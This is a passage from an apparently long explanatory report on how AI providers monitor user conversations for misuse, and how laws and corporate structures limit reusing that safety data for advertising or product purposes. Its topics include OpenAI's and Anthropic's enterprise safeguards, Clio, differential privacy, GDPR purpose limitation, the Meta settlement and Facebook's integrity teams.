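- *Safety Retention* lets OpenAI keep flagged content and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

The legal exception to Private Retention suggests someone can decrypt the content in at least some cases. In its August preview, OpenAI said content on its infrastructure would be encrypted with keys that only the customer controlled. The short description in the developer documentation mentions encryption but not who holds the keys, so a customer would need to check who holds them before relying on the encryption.

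OpenAI began phasing in Private Safety Processing on 22 September. It has also produced the technical white paper it promised, which the developer documentation cites for details of Private Retention. Customers still need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention and must set up the storage themselves.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers and the three large cloud companies. Activity data can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

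When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to Pogorelec, these cases contain no prompts or responses, so the team must look up the conversations in its own storage. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the content, and Anthropic does not use it to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems.

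Customers have to choose these protections. Storing the data themselves, holding their own keys and using fully automated review are separate options, so a company could use the system and still leave its data with Anthropic. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* adds that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. The monitoring presumably works less well if customers delete the data quickly.

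Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta by 24 November. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use its Fable models for internal work with ordinary zero data retention, though it can withdraw this permission.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day data retention as the default, and on 9 November the company extended the rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has therefore not dropped the rule, despite the title of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

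| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer can add its own, without which OpenAI cannot decrypt the records |
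| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | No content, if the customer chooses automated review | The type and severity of an alert |
| Who investigates flags | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Main exceptions | Anthropic keeps flagged or legally required data for longer | Customers must choose each protection | Images of suspected child abuse, and customers whom OpenAI moves to another arrangement |

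### How far each protection prevents commercial reuse

A sales team at an AI provider could read business customers' prompts to find out which customers are asking about a competitor's products.

If a promise is the only protection for customers' content, the team can still look at it. The promise still matters because customers can sue or leave if the company breaks it, but they have to find out first. Twitter used phone numbers collected for account security to target advertising for more than five years before disclosing it.

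Deleting prompts by a set date reduces the number available at any one time. It does little to stop this team, which can search the prompts in minutes and keep the resulting list of customers after the prompts are deleted. Deletion is more useful against people who think of a new use for the prompts years later.

An access log can show afterwards that someone looked at the prompts. Anthropic's reviewers cannot alter their log, which makes it more credible, but it is useful only if someone outside the sales team reads it. Eligible customers can ask for their own record of access, so they don't have to rely entirely on Anthropic to notice a problem. A log that recorded only human access would not show that a program had searched the prompts and returned a list of company names.

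Withholding the key is a much stronger protection, because the team cannot read the stored text even if a manager gives permission. OpenAI says that in its key-management service, it generates a key to encrypt the data, and the customer's cloud account manages the master key needed to unlock that data key. The customer can therefore cut off access by refusing to let the master key be used.

Even this protection has a gap, because the monitoring software must read the text to analyse it. Although the customer controls the key, the AI company or its cloud partner controls the software. If the provider added "interest in a competitor" to the categories it reports, its sales team could learn of that interest without seeing any prompts. There is no evidence that either company has tried this, and customers might notice if one did, since they also receive the alerts.

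Deleting the text also doesn't necessarily delete the scores. Anthropic writes in a help page about its zero-retention agreements that it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI receives the type and severity of each alert. These records contain much less information than a conversation, but they are still judgements about a customer, and a company could use them to decide whom to offer a discount or a new security product.

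### What consumer terms allow

These systems serve businesses, while ChatGPT's ads appear on its Free and Go plans. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Anthropic's new system does not cover its consumer plans either, though those plans have no ads.

| | ChatGPT's consumer plans | Claude's consumer plans |
|---|---|---|
| A chat the user deletes | OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for safety, security, legal reasons and de-identified training data | Anthropic removes it within 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it |
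| Training on ordinary chats | Allowed unless the user opts out | Allowed if the user's settings permit it, in which case Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years |
| A flagged chat | OpenAI may keep it for longer, and trained reviewers may read it | Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven |
| Training on flagged chats | OpenAI's general opt-out covers training, but it may still keep the chat for safety | Allowed for safety-related model improvement, even if the user has opted out |
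| Use in choosing ads | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | No |

A bank that uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep a flagged conversation in its own storage and have its staff investigate it. If an employee writes the same thing on a personal Claude account, Anthropic can keep the text for two years.

The difference partly reflects bargaining power. The customers Anthropic talked to included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These companies could refuse to buy the product. A person using a free chatbot can also leave, but losing one user would hardly affect OpenAI.

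The reason is also practical. When an employee misuses a company's account, the provider can alert the employer. With a personal account, there is no employer to alert, and alerting the owner might only warn the attacker. Most people also don't rent cloud storage or manage encryption keys. A version for consumers would need a different way to investigate serious flags, but it could still prevent advertising systems from reading the logs.

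### How Clio studies conversations in bulk

Providers can also learn from conversations without having staff read them one at a time. Anthropic's researchers described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts a few attributes, such as the language and a short description of the topic. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
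2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers.
3. It discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few different users.
4. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without personal details, and arranges the groups into broader categories.
5. Another check looks for private information that the earlier steps missed.
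6. Analysts browse the titles, summaries and group sizes, but not the conversations.

Suppose 4,000 users ask for help with job applications and three ask about a legal dispute in a small town. With a minimum group size of 100, the analysts would see the first group but not the second, whose summary might reveal who was involved.

When the researchers tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, it reconstructed the pattern of topics with 94% accuracy. That is accurate enough to show what people commonly use a chatbot for, but Clio could still miss rare kinds of misuse, either because they fall in the other 6% or because their group is too small to appear.

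Anthropic uses Clio for both safety and research into how people use Claude. The company used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic then removed the accounts, so safety staff must have had a way to trace a group of conversations back to its users. The company has also used Clio to study which jobs people do with Claude. To the extent that this research guides the product, Anthropic has disclosed using the same tool for safety and product development.

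OpenAI publishes usage statistics in its Signals reports. As with Clio, the same kind of pipeline can serve research or safety, because a program that sorts conversations by topic can count requests for malware as well as requests for recipes.

Aggregating chats protects individuals better than giving analysts the raw text, but the aggregated data can still help a company sell things. For example, an advertising team could learn that people who ask about insomnia often go on to ask about mattresses, without knowing anyone's name.

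### Differential privacy

A minimum group size can fail to protect privacy when someone compares two reports. Suppose a company publishes that 1,000 users in a town asked about bankruptcy, then publishes a count of 1,001 after one more person from the town signs up. Both groups are large, but anyone who knows about the new user can work out that this person asked about bankruptcy.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S,

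Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, the maximum factor is about 1.65.

If each person appears in a count at most once, the company can meet this standard by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. When ε is 0.5, the published number is within six of the true count about 95% of the time. The company might report 1,002 before the new user signs up and 998 afterwards, and nobody could tell what that person had asked. The US Census Bureau used a much more elaborate version of this method to protect its published results from the 2020 census.

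An error of six hardly matters in a count of 1,000, but it makes a count of three useless. Privacy also weakens as a company publishes more reports. Ten such reports about the same people can raise the total ε from 0.5 to 5 and the factor from 1.65 to about 148.

The method is also unsuitable for catching a particular attacker, because it hides every individual's contribution. A safety team could use it to measure whether scams were becoming more common, but would need other data to find the scammers. It limits what the published results reveal about a person, but doesn't restrict what the company does with the original chats.

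### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data while it is stored or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt a prompt before a model can answer it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted text inside a sealed part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot inspect.

OpenAI is testing a product called Private Inference that monitors for misuse without keeping the content. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company introduced the idea on 29 September and began a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. The product is still in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

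Systems of this kind rely on remote attestation. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software requests the identity of the program running on the sealed hardware. The hardware returns a digital fingerprint of the program and a signature based on a secret key built into the chip. If the fingerprint matches an approved version, the customer's software sends the prompt in a form that only that hardware can decrypt. If someone has added a function that copies prompts to an advertising database, the fingerprint changes and the customer's software can withhold the prompt.

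Sealed hardware would close much of the gap left by customer-held keys, provided the monitoring program also ran inside it. Customers could use attestation to check that the program had not changed since someone inspected it. But attestation only establishes which program is running, so an approved program that reports a customer's interest in a competitor would still pass the check.

Someone therefore has to inspect the code, and inspect it again after every update. In a talk summary, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). Appeals are difficult because the provider has to judge whether a flag was correct without seeing the conversation.

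Consumers can get this kind of protection without their own cloud accounts. Since 2024, Apple has used a related design, Private Cloud Compute, for some AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle. OpenAI could in principle offer something similar to free users, but it would have to either run its advertising checks inside the sealed system too or stop using the chat to choose ads.

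### Age proofs that reveal no identity

Companies would not need to collect some oversight data if users could prove a fact directly. With an anonymous age proof, for example, OpenAI could confirm that someone was an adult without predicting their age or asking for a copy of their passport.

The user gets a digital identity document from an organisation that knows their date of birth, such as a government agency. The agency signs the document and the user stores it on a phone. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a document with a valid signature and a birth date at least 18 years ago. The website learns that the user is at least 18, but not their name or date of birth. The agency doesn't have to learn which website asked.

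Google announced in 2025 that it was adding such proofs to its Wallet app, and named the dating service Bumble as a partner. The method avoids creating another collection of identity documents.

The proof shows that the phone contains an adult's document, so a teenager who can unlock a parent's phone may pass. It also excludes adults who have no suitable document, and it does not remove data that a website already holds. If a user proves their age while logged in to ChatGPT, OpenAI can add "adult" to an account that already includes their name, email address and chat history. Many adults will not bother to prove their age, so a company that wants to protect teenagers among its unverified users would still have a reason to estimate ages from what people write.

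## What the law allows safety data to be used for

Customer-held keys and sealed hardware mostly protect businesses that can negotiate for them. People who use free chatbots and social networks depend more on the law. American consumer law mainly requires companies to be truthful about using safety data for other purposes. European law can forbid those uses even if the company disclosed them.

### Broken promises in US law

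The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must point to a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. Twitter's prompts asked users for phone numbers to "Safeguard your account," but the company then used the numbers for advertising, so the prompts were evidence of deception.

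A company cannot correct a misleading prompt by disclosing the truth on another page. In its advice to businesses after the Twitter case, the FTC wrote that "a privacy policy or buried disclaimer cannot taketh away" what the main text promises. But if Twitter's prompt had clearly mentioned advertising, the FTC would have had little deception to punish, even though people locked out of their accounts would still have had to provide a phone number.

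The ban on unfair practices can apply even when a company has been honest. The FTC must show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It made this argument against Avast over the sale of browsing records. The argument would be harder to make about a shoe ad targeted using a phone number someone gave for account security, because the injury is so small.

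Some states have moved closer to the European approach. Texas law, quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, limits collection to data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company has disclosed. The company also needs consent to use the data for a new purpose incompatible with those. But the company still chooses which purposes to disclose, so it can allow itself more uses by listing more purposes.

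### The European compatibility test

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". It must not further process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) treats these as two duties, purpose specification and compatible use.

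The first duty stops a company from choosing a purpose so broad that any use of data would be compatible with it. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities advised that purposes such as marketing, IT security or improving users' experience are usually too vague without more detail.

The second duty requires the company to compare the new purpose with the old one. Unless the person has consented or a specific law permits the new use, the company must consider at least the five factors in Article 6(4).

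Suppose a chatbot company scores messages for distress so it can send people at risk to a safer model. Its product team notices that people whose messages score high often return late at night, and starts using the scores to time their notifications.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | How it applies to the notifications |
|---|---|
| Any link between the two purposes | The link is weak, because one use protects people and the other increases user retention |
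| The context of collection, including the person's relationship with the company | People were confiding in a chatbot and would not expect this use |
| The nature of the data, especially if it is sensitive | The score suggests something about a person's mental health |
| Possible consequences for the person | Someone who is already unwell may sleep less or become more dependent on the chatbot |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes | They help little, because the notification has to reach the person the score describes |

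All five factors count against the company. The result could change if the notification offered a crisis line number, since that purpose is much closer to the original one.

The test can also allow ordinary maintenance. In a 2022 case about the Hungarian internet provider Digi, the EU's highest court accepted that copying customer records into a database to test and fix a system could be compatible with the original purpose. Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required.

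Even if the company won the argument about compatibility, a distress score would face a second obstacle. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids using health data without explicit consent or another specific exception. The same court ruled in 2022 that this protection can cover data that reveals sensitive information indirectly, so a score that implies a mental health problem probably counts as health data.

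The two legal approaches diverge most when the company is open about what it is doing.

| What the company tells users | US deception claim | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the score only for safety | Strong | Very probably unlawful |
| It mentions notifications only in a linked privacy policy | Possible, if the main text suggests a safety-only use | Very probably unlawful |
| It gives a clear notice before the chat but no choice | Weak | Very probably unlawful |
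| It asks separately, and the user agrees | Weak | Lawful if the consent is explicit, informed and freely given |

India's law is stricter than the GDPR in one respect. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it has a closed list of uses that need no consent, and a company's legitimate business interests are not on it. If customers' existing consent does not cover AI training, a company that wants to train on their data must get new consent, anonymise the data, or not use it. Regulators there still have to decide whether data that someone volunteered for one purpose may be used for a closely related one.

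### What the EU's digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, lists Article 5(1)(b) among the provisions the omnibus would amend.

The amendment concerns research and statistics, which the GDPR already favours. An early 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, would treat further processing for these purposes as compatible without the Article 6(4) test if the company had suitable safeguards. This could make it easier to study when distressed people use a chatbot. It should not permit the notifications, because an explanatory passage in the GDPR rules out using statistical results for decisions about particular people.

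A loose definition of research could do more damage, since a company might describe an ordinary A/B test as science. The Commission had proposed changing the definition, but the Council's first draft appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

The more serious dispute is about AI. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb attacks Article 88bis of that position, arguing that it would automatically give companies an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI", including data people entered decades ago. noyb accepts that people could still object in some cases, but points out that they already have this right.

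A legitimate interest is one legal ground for using personal data, but the use must also meet the separate requirement of purpose limitation. Article 88bis, as noyb describes it, would therefore not by itself make the notifications compatible with safety monitoring. An ordinary legitimate interest is also not enough to use health data.

Training is a harder case, because a company with years of safety logs could describe almost any use of them in a new chatbot as AI development. In a paper on the Commission's original proposal, EDRi (2026) warned that the amendments together make it "easier to reframe data reuse as AI development or scientific research". The amendments are not yet law, and White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's position for negotiations with the other EU institutions keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data.

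### EU limits on advertising and combining data

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must not show ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's health, politics or sexual orientation. They also must not use profiling to choose ads for people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Both bans apply even if the user consents, so a platform could not use a person's self-harm score to select ads for them.

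Both bans cover only advertising, so other rules govern notifications and the ranking of posts. The bans apply only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, which may exclude private conversations with a chatbot. The Act does not require platforms to collect more data to identify minors, but a platform that already runs age prediction will find it harder to argue that it did not know a user was a minor.

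The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates. The first six, named in 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper needs consent before it combines personal data from one of its main services with data from another. It can still share data without consent to meet a legal requirement or to protect someone's life.

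Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission treats Meta's advertising system as a separate service from Facebook, so Meta would need a user's consent to move a login phone number from one to the other. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making people either let it combine their data for personalised ads or pay for a subscription. The law would not have covered Twitter's conduct, because the Commission decided in 2024 that the company, now X, was not a gatekeeper.

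### Rules for age-check data

Governments that require age checks have often promised that the information collected will not be used for marketing. Since December 2025, Australia's social media minimum age law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. A platform that collects personal information for this purpose must destroy it afterwards. It can use the information for something else only with voluntary and specific consent, or under a few legal exceptions.

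The text of New York's SAFE for Kids Act is stricter. Companies may use information they collect to determine a user's age only for that purpose, and must delete it immediately after trying to determine it unless another law requires them to keep it. ComplexDiscovery cites a report that the state's detailed rules take effect on 25 January 2027.

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) used to discourage age checks. A company covered by the law generally needs a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, but it may have to collect such information to find out who is under 13. On 25 February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not bring cases under its COPPA rule over information collected solely to check age, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026).

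Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) explains that companies benefit from the policy only if they promptly delete the information they collect to verify age and don't use it for other purposes, such as marketing or profiling. The FTC is in effect offering companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for limiting how they use the information. That protection lasts only until the FTC amends the COPPA rule or withdraws the policy statement, according to Willkie (2026).

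These rules suit a passport photo or face scan, which a company can delete after one check, but they fit age prediction less well. ChatGPT's tool estimates age partly from the topics people discuss and the hours they are active, which OpenAI has other reasons to record. Deleting that data after each estimate would erase much of the user's account.

### The security exception in the children's privacy rule

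To support its "internal operations", a website or app may collect a child's device identifier without parental consent under the COPPA rule. The term covers seven activities, including protecting security.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended this exception, with a compliance deadline of 22 April 2026. Companies may use the information as necessary for the listed activities. According to Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*, their public notices must also explain how they avoid using the identifier to contact a particular person, target behavioural ads, build a profile or do anything else outside the exception. A company that collects an identifier to stop fraud on a children's game therefore cannot use it to target behavioural ads at the child.

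The FTC also proposed to stop companies from relying on the exception to "encourage or prompt use" of a service, for instance through push notifications. This would have covered an example very similar to the distress notifications. Loeb & Loeb (2025), a law firm, reports that the FTC acknowledged concerns about harm to children's physical and mental health but found the proposed wording too broad. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also reports that the FTC left the ban out of the rule. The ban would have been the most direct way to stop these notifications, though other parts of the rule may still prevent some of them.

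### Data terms in the Meta settlement

On 26 August 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general over harm to young users. According to the California Attorney General, the lawsuit alleges, among other things, that Meta illegally collected and used the data of children under 13. Meta denied the allegations. It valued the deals, including a separate agreement with Texas, at roughly $18 billion, of which about $5.3 billion depends on what its competitors do.

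Most coverage concerned time limits for teenagers, but the agreement also has detailed terms on data. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta may keep age-check data and data about known under-13s only for the minimum time needed to determine someone's age, and must then delete it within a reasonable period. There are two exceptions:

- Meta may keep data about under-13s to build and test a model that detects them.
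- It may keep records of which age check a person went through, if it needs these to catch people evading the system. It must delete them within 90 days once they have served that purpose.

Meta must store both kinds of data in the least detailed form that works, and cannot repurpose either unless the law requires it.

The states also agreed not to bring children's privacy claims over data that Meta keeps solely to improve its detection and removal of under-13s. They can still sue if Meta uses the data for ad targeting, marketing or "algorithmic optimization", which includes making its feed more engaging. The FTC did not sign the settlement, so it could sue even over data kept solely for detection and removal.

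The deletion terms have a significant gap because they do not cover the result of an age check, such as "teen" or "adult". Meta needs to keep this result to give teenagers the right settings, but the terms protect it less than the evidence used to produce it.

The settlement limits how often Meta's own age-check methods may mistake a teenager for an adult, an error that can earn a company money. In the first year, they may do so for no more than 7% of users aged 13 to 15 and 14% of those aged 16 and 17. In the second year, the limits fall to 5% and 10%. An accredited outside firm must test the methods annually, so Meta would risk failing a test if it quietly loosened its threshold.

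In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC praises these data protections but objects that Meta can still use behavioural data to keep people on its apps. The agreement therefore limits the reuse of age-check data much more than it limits Meta's wider efforts to retain users.

The terms of Meta's settlement may spread to other companies. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for Meta's offer to pay states more if its competitors accept similar commitments. TikTok's settlement with Alabama a month later repeats some of Meta's language.

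### Orders to delete models

Regulators can also make a company delete what it built with misused data. The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, became the template for such orders. Everalbum had suggested that face recognition would be off unless users turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them. The company also used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition software that it sold to businesses. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to delete the face data it had taken without consent and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

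Similar orders followed. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had illegally collected from children. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home-security camera company, reached a $5.8 million settlement with the FTC over allegations that it had let staff watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring had to delete models and other products derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The FTC later applied the same remedy to Avast.

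Orders to delete a model go further than fines because they take away what the company gained from the violation. Suppose a company misuses safety logs to train a model that will earn $50 million, then pays a $5 million fine. If it can keep the model, it is still $45 million ahead. Deleting only the logs would make little difference, because the model has already been trained on them. Having to delete the model would end those earnings and force the company to pay for training again.

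The threat of having to delete models also gives companies a reason to record which data each model used. Without those records, a company may have to delete models that never used the forbidden data.

Regulators can order the deletion of a face-recognition model much more easily than the deletion of a general chatbot. If a thousand conversations meant only for safety monitoring had entered a chatbot's training data, a regulator might hesitate to destroy a product with hundreds of millions of users. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, wrote in December 2024 that authorities could order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model, but any measure had to be proportionate. The FTC's orders against Everalbum, WW and Ring were all settlements, so those companies never tested the remedy in a contested case.

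A company can also keep some benefits of safety data after deleting it. If it used the data to learn what its competitors' customers wanted, as Meta could with Onavo Protect, it has already made its product decisions, and a deletion order can't remove what its managers learned.

### Purpose limitation for trained models

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want the law to apply earlier, starting when a model is trained. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) and later work, they propose that anyone who trains a model should have to define its purpose, and that nobody should be allowed to use it for anything else. They worry, for example, that a model trained for medical research could be used to score insurance customers or screen job applicants.

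One criticism of the GDPR is that it leaves a gap by covering only personal data. For example, a hospital might train a model on anonymised records and sell it. If the model contains no information about an identifiable patient, the GDPR does not restrict the sale, even though the buyer can use the model to guess at the health of people who were never in the records.

The proposed purpose limitation for models would matter for safety classifiers because a company can delete every old log and score and still reuse the classifier. The GDPR already applies when a company runs a distress classifier on a new user's messages, since those are personal data. The proposed rule would apply earlier, when the company adapts the classifier for marketing or passes it to someone else.

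*Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) supports making companies disclose concrete purposes, but acknowledges the objection that developers cannot predict every use. It also describes how developers routinely adapt a pre-trained language model to new tasks. A narrow purpose would prevent much of this useful work, while one as broad as "assisting users" would rule out almost nothing. A disclosure requirement therefore suits a distress classifier better than a general chatbot.

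A strict rule could also block beneficial reuse, such as the study that found racial bias in health-risk software. An exception for audits would allow such studies, but the law would have to define an audit narrowly enough that a marketing study could not qualify as one.

Enforcement would be difficult too, because a model's file does not show why someone is using it, so regulators would have to rely on records. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit catalogue, provides a precedent. It requires a developer who relies on consent for a specific purpose to document that the model uses personal data only for that purpose. Such records would help an auditor who visited the company, but would not reveal a copy of the model running elsewhere.

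### How violations came to light and what they cost

Outsiders or the companies themselves brought the best-known cases to public attention.

| Case | Who made it public | How long it lasted | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's security phone numbers | University researchers and a news site | More than two years | A small part of the case that led to a $5 billion penalty |
| Twitter's security contact details | Twitter | More than five years | $150 million |
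| Avast's browsing records | A consumer group credits journalists | About six years | $16.5 million in the US, plus a Czech fine of about €13.7 million whose amount a court cancelled |

Twitter's penalty was about $26 million for each year that it matched security details for advertising, or less than 1% of its 2019 advertising revenue. Jumpshot took in tens of millions of dollars from selling Avast users' data, so the US settlement may not have exceeded those earnings.

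A penalty also has to make up for violations that nobody discovers. If a company expects to gain $30 million from a violation and thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being caught, only a penalty above $90 million would make it expect to lose money. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which could be large enough, but a court may later cancel the amount, as happened to the Czech fine.

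Regulators in both the US and Europe pursued Avast. The FTC relied partly on Avast's broken promises, while the Czech regulator needed to show only that the company had no legal basis. Europe's stronger rule made the violation easier to prove, but did not help regulators discover it sooner.

Twitter and Jumpshot both had outside customers, who knew something about the products. A company that used distress scores to time its notifications would not need a customer or a partner, and users who got a notification at 11 p.m. could not tell why it came then.

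Lawsuits can expose such decisions by forcing companies to hand over internal records. According to EPIC, the states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, obtained this way. The eight states now suing OpenAI could seek similar evidence. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, those states also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent, so the records they request may cover how OpenAI uses data as well as what it promised about safety.

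## Who inside and outside a company controls safety data

A manager with authority over both sides settles most disputes over safety data, so it matters who reports to whom. Few of these disputes reach a court.

A safety team's chances of getting a change approved depend heavily on how the company assigns the decision, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a chatbot company's safety team wants its distress detector to intervene on weaker signs of distress, and a test suggests that this would reduce daily users by 1%. If the head of safety reports to the head of growth, the person deciding has a target for daily users to meet. If the two are equals, the chief executive has to weigh a measured loss of users against an estimate of harm avoided. If the safety team can go ahead unless the chief executive stops it, the growth team has to persuade the chief executive that the risk of leaving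 the detector unchanged is acceptable.

### Facebook's integrity teams

Facebook is the best-documented case because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied internal documents and gave them to US regulators and Congress in 2021. The company calls its work against harmful content "integrity." According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, the Civic Integrity team started in 2018 as an offshoot of the group that built election reminders, and Zuckerberg at first gave it no extra staff.

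The growth team had a much stronger position. A column in Asharq Al-Awsat cites Steven Levy's history of the company, which describes the team as practically part of top management. It also cites a former executive who placed two growth leaders, Naomi Gleit and Javier Olivan, in Zuckerberg's inner circle. A reorganisation in May 2018 put advertising, security and growth in one division under Olivan.

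In December 2020, weeks after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team. Heath's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reports that the team's roughly 300 employees joined a larger organisation, Central Integrity, under Guy Rosen. Former employees quoted by Nieman Lab said that management had grown tired of the team's criticism. Facebook later replied that it had merged the team, not disbanded it, to apply its election work to other problems such as health misinformation. Both accounts could be true, because a specialist team can gain reach by joining a larger one and still lose a leader who would take disagreements to top executives.

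Facebook also weighed safety changes against engagement. Bloomberg reports that integrity staff had to explain any possible effect on growth and engagement before a launch. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes a similar rule for machine-learning models, which Facebook discarded if they reduced engagement too much. The weakened "bad for the world" demotion of 2020 fits this pattern.

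The safety tools were also weak compared with the software they were correcting. An internal report from October 2019 warned that demoting a harmful post by 90% might not be enough, because the feed amplified some posts hundreds of times. A post amplified 300 times and then demoted by 90% still gets 30 times its normal reach. The report also expressed concern that the feed was "becoming an arms race" between teams whose code worked against each other.

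Staff also proposed demoting posts that users had reshared from people they didn't know, which Facebook's data linked to misinformation. Haugen said the company rejected this because it would have reduced the amount of content on the site. Joe Osborne, the Facebook spokesman, said the company did use the measure, but only rarely because it also affected harmless posts.

Zuckerberg sometimes set the strength of a safety measure himself. Lawfare's review of Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code* describes a 2017 plan to reduce the reach of posts that were unusually popular with people who posted hundreds of times a day. The change improved almost every integrity metric. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that a policy executive had objected to the plan, and that Zuckerberg approved it but cut its weight by 80%.

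Safety work at Facebook competed with political interests as well as growth. According to an internal document from December 2020, the Public Policy team, which deals with elected officials, would "commonly veto launches" that hurt politically sensitive figures. The author wanted a firewall between political staff and the people designing the platform, like the one between a newspaper's business and editorial sides. Osborne replied that the team setting Facebook's content rules also consulted staff responsible for safety, human rights and civil rights.

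In an affidavit quoted in The Week's *New Facebook whistleblower alleges company wanted to avoid 'a fight'*, another former member of the Integrity team alleged that Facebook "prizes growth and profits" over fighting threats to the public. Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy management, denied this in an interview carried by Fortune (2021): "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety."

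Haugen chose which documents to copy, so they may exaggerate how often Facebook overruled safety staff. They are still good evidence that the company's procedure required those staff to account for lost engagement. Osborne mainly argued that Facebook had to balance free expression against safety. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why people with growth targets decided the balance.

Meta reorganised again in 2022. While cutting costs, it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which examined ethical problems with products, according to Fortune (2022). It also merged the groups that moderated ads and users' posts, and Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported that they would share goals, tools and policies. Sharing tools may have improved ad checks, but in 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers was working under a limit on how much revenue it could cost the company.

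### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

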